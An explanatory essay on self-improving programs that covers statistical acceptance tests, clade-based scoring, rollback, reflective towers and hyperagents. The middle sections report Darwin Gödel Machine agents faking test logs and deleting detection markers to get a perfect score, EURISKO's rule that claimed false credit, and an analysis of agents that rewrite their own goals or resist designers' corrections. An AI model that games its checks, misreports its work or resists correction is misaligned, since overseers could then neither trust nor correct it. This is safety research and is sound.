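This result depends on several assumptions. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, so the system must finalize the variant before it draws the confirmation tasks. The system must install the same program it tested, and no change may alter the scoring, the test or the record of the budget. If U also stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement.

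This is much weaker than the Gödel machine's optimality theorem, which compares each change with everything that further search might find. It also doesn't guarantee progress, since a system that rejects every change never makes a false acceptance.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem where they could calculate every change's true effect. Over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, a rule based only on a quick eight-task screening made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of runs, while the full method made none. But the final success rate rose only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, and the full method used about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5 per cent test for each change, with no overall budget, also made no false acceptances and used slightly fewer evaluations than the full method.

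In four further simulations, the overall budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, not harmful ones. It also rejected useful changes more often, so final utility was lower.

Another experiment applied the method to a program that classifies images. The first change, a lower learning rate, looked 11.7 points better during development. In 25,000 confirmation draws, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone was right 954 times, so the system adopted the change. The next change looked 0.43 points better during development. The counts for this change were 401 and 405, and the system rejected it.

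### What strict tests reject

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several acceptance rules on agents that edited their own scaffolds. They used two language models and three sets of tasks, with 200 tasks for deciding on changes and 300 for measuring the results. Their own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, where the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of accepting even one. These are the averages over the six combinations:

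| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| ZayxShawn's betting test | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | none accepted |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted almost no variants because 200 tasks provide too little evidence for its tests. Under the simple Hoeffding test that Wu and colleagues describe, with 200 tasks and a significance level of 0.025, a variant must score more than 19 percentage points above the current version to pass.

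The rule with no safeguards did surprisingly well. TRUST led it by 1.2 points, or about 1.3 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show that TRUST reaches higher final scores. The difference in stability is clearer. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5 points with no safeguards and 0.05 points under TRUST.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also much looser than its results. With the experiment's settings, it allows up to 30 per cent of accepted changes, on average, to make the agent at least 10 points worse. The guarantee assumes that reusing the same tasks inflates scores by no more than a chosen amount, and Gao and colleagues don't have a way to find the right amount from data.

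A more basic difficulty is that a program's changes can affect the tasks it later faces. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and leaves open whether its guarantee still holds when this happens. Sengupta also left the test for scaffold edits out of the live coding experiments because it took too long. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that, for programs that change how they learn, general guarantees that results will carry over to new data hold only if there is a limit on the complexity of the models they can turn themselves into. Without such a limit, a program could become flexible enough to memorise any set of test tasks.

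### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Even a perfectly accurate score may measure the wrong thing, because a variant can be good at its tasks but produce poor successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested Zhang and colleagues' assumption that better coders are better self-improvers. They found that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's score correlated only weakly with the score of its best descendant. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match.

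They propose a different measure, named clade-metaproductivity. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. For an agent a in an archive T, the measure is

`CMP(T, a) = E[ U(best agent in the clade of a when the search ends) ]`

where "best" means the agent that the system itself would select. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

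`estimate(a) = tasks solved by the clade / tasks tried by the clade`

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its three children solved 8 of 20 each. Agent B solved 10 of 20, and its children solved 13, 12 and 13. A has the better score, 60 per cent against 50. But A's clade solved 36 of 80 tasks, or 45 per cent, while B's solved 48 of 80, or 60 per cent. The system would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, especially early in the search, so that the system still sometimes chooses from clades with few results.

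The estimate also makes better use of a small number of tests, because it uses 80 results per clade instead of 20 per agent. For a new agent with no descendants, though, it is the agent's own score. It is also an average, while the measure concerns the best descendant. Wang and colleagues reduce this gap by testing promising agents more often, so those agents count for more in the average.

The system tests agents on one task at a time and can stop testing a weak one at any point. After N tests, it adds a new agent only if the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents. After 800 tests, the archive would hold about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each.

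### When the measure would match a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact value of this measure could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it runs or what happened before.
- The machine knows the utility function and has a complete set of axioms.
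- Finding proofs costs nothing.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

In this setting the machine only chooses between a parent and its newest child. The measure gives the expected final score after each choice, so the machine can compare two numbers instead of needing a proof.

The assumptions remove most of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build, including the resources that proofs require and the statements that can't be proved or disproved. The theorem supports the choice of what to measure, but it doesn't establish how close the estimate is to the true value, so the evidence that the estimate works has to come from experiments.

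### Results and cost

Wang and colleagues compared three systems that started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always edits its best version so far.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor time | Polyglot | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
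| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

Compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the time needed fell by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. Part of this saving comes from running many edits and tests in parallel, not from the new measure. All the experiments together cost about $5,000. A single SWE-bench run by Zhang and colleagues cost about $22,000, but it used different models.

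The difference in scores is much less certain. The lead of 56.7 per cent over 53.3 per cent is only two tasks out of 60, 34 solved against 32. Confirming a 3.3-point lead would take about 700 tasks, even if the two agents' results differed on only 10 per cent of them. The estimate's correlation with later success, 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, is better evidence for the idea. However, the estimate has an advantage over an agent's own score because it uses the results of the agent's descendants.

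In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tried the first and last agents on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. The rate rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6 per cent with the same model, one task fewer than the last agent.

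The Huxley-Gödel Machine has no error budget and doesn't need one while it searches, because a weak agent in the archive wastes some tests but doesn't replace anything. The risk comes when the system installs one of its agents as the program that people use. A designer could therefore run the search on noisy scores and save the fresh tasks for that decision. One confirmation at the end of a search with 80 variants would use one level of the error budget instead of 80.

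## How can a program change itself without breaking itself or its tests?

Even after a variant passes its tests, replacing the running program with it may stop the program from working, or even from undoing the change. A program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its own tests, and then a high score no longer shows that it has improved.

### Changing the running program or changing a copy

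A program can modify itself in place while it runs, or modify a copy that may later take over. Steunebrink, who called these methods "in vivo" and "ex vivo", told Muehlhauser that an in-place change may be irreversible, so a program must be very sure of what it is doing.

The tower language Black shows how this can happen. Suppose a program replaces `base-eval`, the level 1 procedure that sorts expressions by kind, with a faulty version that gives 0 as the value of everything:

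```
(exec-at-metalevel
  (set! base-eval
    (lambda (exp env cont) (cont 0))))
```

The user sees the fault and types a command to restore a saved copy of the old procedure. But Black passes that command to `base-eval` like any other expression, so Black prints 0 and changes nothing. A fault in the rule for `if` would be much less serious, because the repair command doesn't contain an `if`. Changing code in place is therefore most dangerous when a repair would have to use that code.

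Changes that disable a program are common. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, just over half of the new agents could still edit code. Each change was made to a copy, so Zhang and colleagues could discard the agents that no longer worked. If a single agent had changed itself in place, with the same chance of success each time, it would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of still being able to edit code after ten changes.

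An older program, which Lenat describes in *EURISKO*, had even less success. He built it at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. He stored its control code, which decided what it worked on next, in the same form as its other knowledge so that the program could change it. These changes "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's limited knowledge of programming.

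Working on a copy has dangers too. Steunebrink pointed out that stopping a flawed but powerful successor may be technically impossible or unethical. A copy of the program's text also lacks the original's unfinished work, so the system has to either finish that work before the switch or transfer it to the new version.

### Saved versions and protected machines

The simplest safeguard is rollback, saving the program before a change and restoring the saved version if something goes wrong. The code that restores it must be outside the part that changed, or it may fail too, as the repair command did in Black. Zhang and colleagues' archive meets this condition because it keeps every working agent and a record of the changes that led to it.

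Rollback can't undo what the faulty version has already done to the outside world. For example, Black's rule for storing past results made the procedure `next` hand out ticket number 1 over and over. Restoring the old rule repairs `next`, but several customers now hold the same ticket. If the program has been recording sales since the last save, going back to that save erases the correct records along with the wrong ones. Rollback also can't help until a person or another program notices the fault.

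A second safeguard is a virtual machine that its programs can't crash, like Sleight's. If a process cripples itself, the machine keeps running it. Other processes survive and can repair it, since every process in Sleight can inspect and modify the others. But a faulty process can use the same access to damage a healthy one.

Nivel and Thórisson's *Self-Programming* describes Ikon Flux, a system that prevents some of this damage. Ikon Flux, which Nivel began developing in 1998, lets a designer group code into sub-systems. A sub-system can read and write the whole memory, while code outside can read the sub-system's code but not alter it. A designer could put the repair code in a sub-system to protect it from faults elsewhere, but then the rest of the program couldn't fix the repair code if it were faulty.

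Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can do to the computer it runs on. They also set strict time limits so that a variant stuck in an endless loop couldn't hold up the search. They published their code with a warning that model-written programs may still "behave destructively" because of the model's limited ability or alignment. A sandbox contains much of this damage during testing, but it can't show how a variant will behave once it is connected to real files and users.

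### Replacing a program in stages

Staged replacement gives a new version more work as evidence builds up that it performs well, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine gives promising agents more tests. An online service can first run both versions on every request but send users only the old version's answers. The new version might then handle one request in a hundred, and later all of them, while the old version stays ready to take over again.

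This catches common faults quickly, but rare ones can get through. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. If n randomly chosen requests have produced no failures, a designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about

`3 / n`

Ruling out a fault that occurs more than once in 10,000 requests therefore takes about 30,000 requests without a failure. Slow faults can also go undetected. A table of past results that never discards anything might work well for a month and then fill the computer's memory.

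A faulty change can also pass its tests because the damage is somewhere the tests don't look. Suppose a program replaces the slow Fibonacci procedure with this one:

```
(define step
  (lambda (k a b)
    (if (= k 0)
        a
        (step (- k 1) b (+ a b)))))

(define fib
  (lambda (n) (step n 0 1)))
```

The procedure `step` holds two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers and moves k places along the sequence. It needs only 21 calls to compute fib(20). It gives the right answer for every whole number from 0 upwards, which can be proved by induction, so it passes any test that uses only such numbers.

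Now suppose two other programs run in the same Lisp system. One uses −1 to mark missing entries in a list and calls `fib` on every entry. The old `fib` returned any number below 2 unchanged, so −1 came out as −1. The new version counts down from −1 to −2, −3 and so on without reaching 0, so the program hangs. The other program never calls `fib`, but it has its own one-argument procedure called `step`, which moves a figure across the screen. The new definition of `step` has overwritten it, so this program stops with an error the next time it tries to move the figure.

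Running the old and new versions of `fib` side by side on real requests would reveal the first fault as soon as a −1 arrived. It would probably miss the second, because `fib` itself gives the right answers. Rollback might not fix the second fault either. If the system restores only the old definition of `fib`, the new `step` stays in place and the figure still can't move. The system must save everything that a change alters, which can be more than the programmer meant to change.

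### Growing by small additions

Another approach is to change only part of the program at a time. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a system that starts from a small amount of hand-written code, called a seed. As it runs, AERA builds models of its surroundings and of itself, which it uses to make predictions and plans. It also adds components and removes those that perform poorly. Steunebrink, who worked on AERA, hoped this would let a system grow stably over a long time.

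In Ikon Flux, the earlier design, programs are made of 64-byte fragments of code. They all run in parallel and have no side effects, except for the code that operates external devices. Each program has one number that controls how long it lasts and another that controls whether it is active. Other programs can raise or lower these numbers, so a poor program can be deactivated or removed without anyone rewriting the code around it. The system also records each rewrite and which program made it.

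Nivel and Thórisson chose experiment over proof because they thought a complete set of axioms for a machine's hardware and operating system was far beyond current engineering, especially since both kept changing. Ikon Flux and AERA instead work from partial models and correct them with experience.

Some evidence suggests that this can work outside a laboratory. In 2005, Loki, a system built on Ikon Flux, controlled stage equipment for a live theatre production. It had about 300,000 objects and ran for a total of 20 days while the actors and the script kept changing. The project lacked the time and money for a formal evaluation. A prototype of AERA later learned to hold a conversation with people by observing others. Neither project compared small additions with complete rewrites on the same job, so neither shows that additions are safer.

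Small additions can also fail in ways that are hard to see. A rule that closes a valve during a flood may go unused for years, and a system that removes components that haven't succeeded recently might delete it. Additions that work well alone can conflict. If two rules each turn the heating down by five degrees when a room is too warm, the room will end up too cold. The approach also depends on measuring each component's performance correctly, and a program may be able to change those measurements.

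### Raising the score without doing the task

EURISKO, an early self-modifying program, represented concepts and rules of thumb as the same kind of record, so its rules could examine and modify other rules. Each record had a worth from 0 to 1,000, which measured how useful it had been, and named its creator, either a person or the rule that had produced it. Rules that produced good discoveries gained worth.

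*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts a run in which the worth of one new rule kept rising, as if the program had made a valuable discovery. Lenat found that the rule only looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg add that this false credit would cause the program to use the rule more often.

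The rule could cheat without anyone designing it to, because EURISKO made new rules by changing and combining old ones and favoured those with the most credit, however they had got it. Lenat caught this one because he examined the program's work himself. During the long runs for his best-known experiment, he went through the results every morning and removed rules he thought were invalid. An automatic check that accepted rules based on worth alone would have kept the false rule.

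The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem four decades later. According to Sakana AI, an agent sometimes produced a log of successful tests that it hadn't run. The false log became part of the language model's input, so the agent later proceeded as though its changes had passed.

The researchers then created a score for this fault and had the system try to raise it. Many of the changes addressed the problem. But some agents removed the markers the researchers used to detect false logs, even though the instructions explicitly forbade this. One agent got a perfect score this way without solving the problem. The researchers discovered this from the system's record of every code change. Sakana AI notes that this case was easy to detect, but that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

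In all these cases the formula for the score stayed the same. The EURISKO rule changed the record of who had made each discovery, and the agents changed the information the detector needed. A designer therefore has to protect a test's records and evidence as well as its formula. The people who found the problems checked what the program had done as well as its score. Such checks may get harder, since Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to oversee.

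A program can also exploit a test without altering it. Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for Traveller, a war game in which players build imaginary spaceships on a fixed budget, and its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules. This was fine because his aim was to win, but if the game had been a test of real ship design, bad ships would have scored well.

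### Would an agent change its own goal?

A program can raise its score most directly by replacing its goal with an easier one. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid this, because its current goal is more likely to be met if it keeps pursuing that goal. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for some agents.

In this model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will use from the next step onwards. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and later ones are discounted by a factor γ per step. The designer judges the agent by its initial utility function.

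Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Changes to itself that it takes into account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | changes to how it scores outcomes | it adopts a function that is always 1 |
| Ignorant | the one it has now | none | it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | the one it has now | changes to how it will act | it makes only harmless changes |

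Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A fault in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that gives 1 in every situation. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is

`1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10`

Suppose good play earns an average reward of 0.5 per move, for a total of 5. After the change, every move would satisfy the agent equally, so it would have no reason to play well. Suppose its real reward would then fall to 0.1 per move, for a total of about 1.

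The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and makes the change. The realistic agent judges both futures by its present function, so it compares 1 with 5 and leaves its goal alone. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing well whatever it does to itself, so it expects 5 either way and has no reason to make or avoid the change.

The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent chooses the best actions by its original utility function, and a possible change to itself would lead to worse actions in a situation it might actually face. Its forecast includes those worse actions, so the change has a lower expected value than staying the same, and the agent rejects it. The next version therefore also chooses the best actions, and the same argument applies to the version after that. The agent can still make changes that leave its behaviour equally good, such as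 computing the same moves faster.

Everitt and colleagues credit Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring with discussing an equivalent way of valuing the future in 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value will not choose to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers ties, showing that when several options look equally good and the agent picks one arbitrarily, the change it makes is harmless.

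Systems that test their variants can follow the same condition by scoring both versions with the present tests:

`u_present(new version) > u_present(old version)`

If a variant could bring its own scoring function, it could always win by giving itself full marks.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. A program that edits its code with a language model usually doesn't, as shown by the many agents that lost the ability to edit code. Such a program could judge the future by its present goal and still damage itself by mistake.

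The theorem also covers only the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Its utility function would stay the same, but the information going into it would be false. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents changed their score in much the same way when they removed the markers. Having an agent judge the future by its present goal is not enough to prevent this kind of tampering.

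Protecting the goal also creates a problem if the designers got the goal wrong. Suppose the designers of the chess agent decide that it should sometimes let beginners win. A realistic agent will resist this change, because the change means losing games under its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that, similarly, an agent meant to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning. They also note that an agent meant to explore may stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

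### Which level to keep out of reach

A designer can deal with some of these problems by preventing the program from changing part of the system. In AERA, Nivel and colleagues exclude "the management of motivations" from rewriting, because a system that changed it might break its designers' constraints. Zhang and colleagues kept the selection of parents fixed, and they suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could test and stop the rest of the system.

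To protect the tests, the designer has to put the acceptance rule inside the unreachable interpreter at the top of the reflective tower, or in a separate process that the tower can't write to. If the rule is ordinary code at level 5, a program at level 0 can climb to level 6 and change how level 5 works. The top interpreter won't prevent this, because it runs any acceptance rule, including a corrupted one.

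The protected part needs to include the tasks, the scoring, the records and the means of stopping or restoring the program. It should also collect its own evidence. If it had run the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents itself, a false log would not have affected the result. The program should also be unable to read the answers to the test tasks, since it could copy them and pass without altering anything.

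An objection to this design is that a program can improve only as far as its fixed tests can measure. Once a version of `fib` gives the right answers for 0 to 20, those tests can't show whether another version is more accurate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the same concern on a larger scale, suggesting that self-improvement may stall because developers can't expand feedback and evaluation fast enough without lowering their quality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-ended improvement needs either a continuing supply of outside resources, such as data and contact with an environment, or something that present architectures lack. On this view, a program would eventually also have to improve its own tests.

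Tests can develop without the program controlling them. Chess programs have improved for decades under the same definition of a win because stronger opponents provided harder tests. People can also repair a test, as the organisers of the Traveller tournament did when they changed the rules to remove loopholes EURISKO had found. The program can even propose better tests, provided that the existing tests or the people in charge determine whether they are adopted. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows a strict form of this rule by using its present utility function to judge any new one.

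This reply answers the claim that a program must control its own tests to keep improving, but someone or something outside the program must still supply harder tasks and check that they measure the right thing. If the program took over that job, it could choose easier tests. Keeping the tests open to correction by people is a harder problem, because a realistic agent has a reason to block any correction that would make it pursue a different goal. The designer therefore has to protect people's access to the tests as carefully as the tests themselves.

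## What does a tower offer that editing source code does not?

Most of the measured gains described so far came from edits to ordinary source code, which did not require a reflective tower. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, changed copies of their own Python code, and a fixed program then started each copy and tested it. The case for a tower therefore depends on changes that a program can make from inside its interpreter but can't easily make by rewriting its source code.

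### Changing the rules in the middle of a run

A tower lets a program change its rules without stopping. Suppose a Black program is processing 1,000 records and reaches `(/ 12 x)` at record 400, where x is 0. In many languages, the division causes an error, the program loses its unfinished work, and someone has to correct the file and start again. In Black, a level 1 rule for applying procedures can catch the division before it runs. The rule receives the continuation, so it can note the faulty record and pass a placeholder value to the continuation. The program then processes the remaining 600 records and keeps the results of the first 399.

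The new rule applies to all the program's interpreted code at once, including procedures that had started but not finished when the program installed the rule. Editing a source file does not affect a program that is already running.

Programmers have partial substitutes for a tower. A program can save its results after each record, so a restart loses little. Scheme's built-in `call/cc` lets a program hold its remaining work without a tower, though the program can only resume that work and can't inspect it. In Python, a running program can assign a new procedure to an existing name, a technique called monkey patching. Gödel Agent, a language-model system, improves itself this way. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it reads its current code, measures its performance, patches the code with changes the model wrote, and calls its main procedure again.

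Monkey patching is enough for many changes a program might need while running, but it works by replacing named things, so it can't change how Python looks up a local variable or carries out an `if`. Programs written in Black can change the equivalent rules in a few lines.

### Watching from one level up

A program in a tower can also measure itself without adding to its own text, as Black's level 1 counter did for `fib`. Counting code inside `fib` would have done look-ups of its own, which the programmer would have had to separate from the ones being measured.

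In *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, Valitutti and Trautteur (2017) modified a meta-circular Lisp interpreter so that it carries out each step of a program twice. It first runs the step as usual, then runs the text of the step again in a second process, with extra instructions that can examine the whole program. A system could try out a change in the second process before applying it to the original. The prototype doesn't yet pass changes back to the original, and they leave open whether the method is fast enough for complex programs.

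This required one modified interpreter, not an endless stack. Ordinary profilers already record how often a program calls each procedure and how long the calls take, which is what most programmers want to measure. The examples in the tower literature also mostly change level 1, so they are better evidence for having an open interpreter than for having many levels.

This access also makes code harder to improve safely, because a reflective procedure can see the text of its arguments. `(+ x 3)` and `(+ 3 x)` always have the same value, but `(f (+ x 3))` and `(f (+ 3 x))` can differ if f is a reflective procedure that returns the first item after the plus sign. A tool that speeds up programs by replacing expressions with equivalent ones would therefore have to account for what every procedure does with text. In *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, Kavvos (2017) cites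 a theorem on this problem that Wand proved in 1998, and takes it to mean that there is no useful account of what programs in a reflective tower mean. That seems too strong, since Wand and Friedman's 1988 definition does determine what a Brown program will do. But the definition is little help in showing that two different programs are interchangeable.

### A program can obtain its own text without a tower

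In Lisp, the value of this expression is the expression itself:

```
((lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x)))
 '(lambda (x) (list x (list 'quote x))))
```

The first line is a procedure, and the second is a quoted copy of it. The procedure receives the copy as x and makes a list of two items, x and a quoted x. That list is the whole expression, so a Lisp system that runs the program prints the program's own text.

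A program can do other things with its text too. If `size` is a procedure that counts the symbols in an expression, the following program returns the number of symbols in itself:

```
((lambda (x) (size (list x (list 'quote x))))
 '(lambda (x) (size (list x (list 'quote x)))))
```

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, before there were computers to run such programs, that something like this is always possible. His second recursion theorem states that for every program p with two inputs there is a program p* such that, for every input d,

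`p*(d) = p(p*, d)`

Running p* on d gives the same result as running p on the text of p* together with d. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) gives Kleene's short proof. The proof uses a specialiser like the one in Futamura's projections, where spec(q, s) is the program q with its first input fixed at s.

1. Write a program r such that r(q, d) = p(spec(q, q), d).
2. Let p* be spec(r, r).
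3. Then p*(d) = r(r, d) = p(spec(r, r), d) = p(p*, d).

Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program its own text but not the state of its current run. The program can't learn from the text what value a variable currently has or what work remains. The text is also a copy, so editing it changes nothing until something runs the edited version. These limits matter for repairs in the middle of a run, but not for a system that creates new versions and tests them before use.

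A program that uses its own text can run very slowly. Jones describes one that computes factorials by running its own text on smaller and smaller numbers through an interpreter. To compute n!, the interpreter interprets itself n levels deep, and the running time grows exponentially. Jones and three colleagues had avoided this in 1989 by adding two reflective features. A symbol, `*`, gave a program its own text, and the program could call the interpreter that was already running it. The time then grew only in proportion to n, but every program had to run under an interpreter. Present-day coding agents avoid the problem more simply, by opening the file that contains their code.

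### Are all forms of self-modification equally powerful?

Phil Goetz raised this question in an online discussion of self-improving AI. A Lisp program might have a pointer to its own running code, a Perl program might replace entries in its table of procedures, and a Prolog program might add new rules to itself. Goetz asked whether these methods all have the same power to improve a program, much as all general-purpose languages can compute the same functions. He also noted that two programs could improve each other without either changing itself, just as two Lisp procedures can recurse by calling each other.

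One reader replied with a measure called the emulation penalty. For an agent A and a program P that could run on A's machine, compare the fastest way A can emulate P with running P directly:

`penalty(A) = max over P of (time for A to emulate P) / (time to run P directly)`

The reader put the penalty at 1 for an agent that can write and run assembly code, which corresponds closely to the machine's own instructions, and guessed 10 to 100 for an agent limited to a higher-level language. An agent that had to work through each step on an external paper tape would have a penalty in the billions or more.

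In Amin and Rompf's timings, Purple computed the factorial of 9 about 234 times more slowly when interpreted than when compiled, so an agent that could add only interpreted code would be slower by roughly that factor on this program. In Pink, the factor was about 16. The true slowdowns are probably larger, since hand-written machine code might be faster than the compiled versions and other programs might slow down more.

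A 16-fold slowdown would outweigh a change that makes a program 10 per cent faster, but it matters much less when the agent finds a better method. Storing past results cuts the number of calls for fib(20) by a factor of 561, so even if each call took 234 times as long, the new version would be about 2.4 times faster than the old one. For fib(30), the calls fall from 2,692,537 to 59, and the new version would be about 195 times faster with the same slowdown.

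The methods Goetz asks about therefore have the same power if they allow general computation and time doesn't matter, but not otherwise. A tower doesn't reduce the penalty by itself, and each extra interpreted level increases it unless a compiler removes the overhead.

A single number also can't fully describe the slowdown from a typical Lisp interpreter, which Jones notes depends on the program being interpreted. For example, finding a variable may take longer in a longer environment, so on an idealised machine with unlimited memory the slowdown might have no maximum. The measure also doesn't cover whether the agent could think of a better program, which depends on how well it understands the code it can change.

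### The layers of a language-model agent

A present-day agent consists of several layers, and its access to them varies:

| Layer | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent change it? | Can the agent understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | yes, as ordinary files | yes, if its designers allow it | mostly, since the code has names and comments |
| Inference code, which runs the model | only if it has access to the machine running the model | only with the same access | mostly, though fast versions are intricate |
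| Weights | only if it has access to the file that holds them | only with that access, by further training or by overwriting numbers | very little |
| Training code | only if the developer provides it | only with the developer's permission, and the change affects later training | the code mostly, its effects on the model much less |
| Hardware | manuals and some measurements | little beyond settings, such as the number of processors | in outline, since detailed designs are often secret |

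If the inference code is like an interpreter, the weights are like the program it runs. The inference code mostly multiplies and adds, and the weights determine what answer comes out. Someone who reads `(< n 2)` in `fib` can see that changing the 2 to a 3 would make fib(2) return 2 instead of 1. A large model might have 70 billion unnamed weights, and each answer depends on many of them, so someone who changes one weight usually has to run the model to find out what the change does. Researchers have linked patterns inside some models to recognisable ideas, but nobody can yet turn a whole large model into code that a programmer could edit line by line.

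A tower wouldn't solve this problem. Reifying a 3-Lisp program's state produces a table of variables and their values, such as x = 2, but reifying a language model's state halfway through a sentence would produce long lists of unlabelled numbers.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss what complete access would involve. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a changed text. They conjecture that a system needs this kind of self-simulation to keep improving without human help. They review experiments and find that language models can monitor themselves to some extent, but they find no evidence that any has complete access to its own workings. They also describe GENOME, which applies mutation and selection to small sets of added weights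 and so can improve them without understanding them.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't edit the procedure that proposed changes, which people had designed for coding tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can change that procedure too.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that can edit the whole program, including itself. The first version was deliberately simple. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the answer. Its meta agent had tools for running commands and editing files, and its main instruction was to modify any part of the code. The meta agent could also see earlier results and how many rounds remained. The system kept an archive and chose parents in much the same way as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

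Zhang and colleagues chose two tasks where doing well doesn't require skill at editing code for agents. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robotics, it wrote the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. The practice task was to make the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. Each version of the system had 100 rounds and ran five times. These are the median scores on the final tests, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

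| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

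The gap in paper review looks larger than it is. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model was always wrong about the papers. At one point in the search, an agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time, so an agent with the right format could get about half right without any judgment. The robotics result is better evidence. The full system scored 0.372, compared with 0.213 with a fixed meta agent, and the intervals don't overlap.

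Zhang and colleagues report that the full system's lead over the fixed meta agent is statistically significant on both tasks, but its lead over the version that people had adapted is not. An editable procedure therefore seems to have replaced the human work of adapting the system to each task, without clearly doing better. It brought no advantage in coding either. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

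A further experiment measured the meta agents more directly. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and allowed it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. Every starting task agent had a median score of 0.0, so the final score was also the gain:

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds |
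|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

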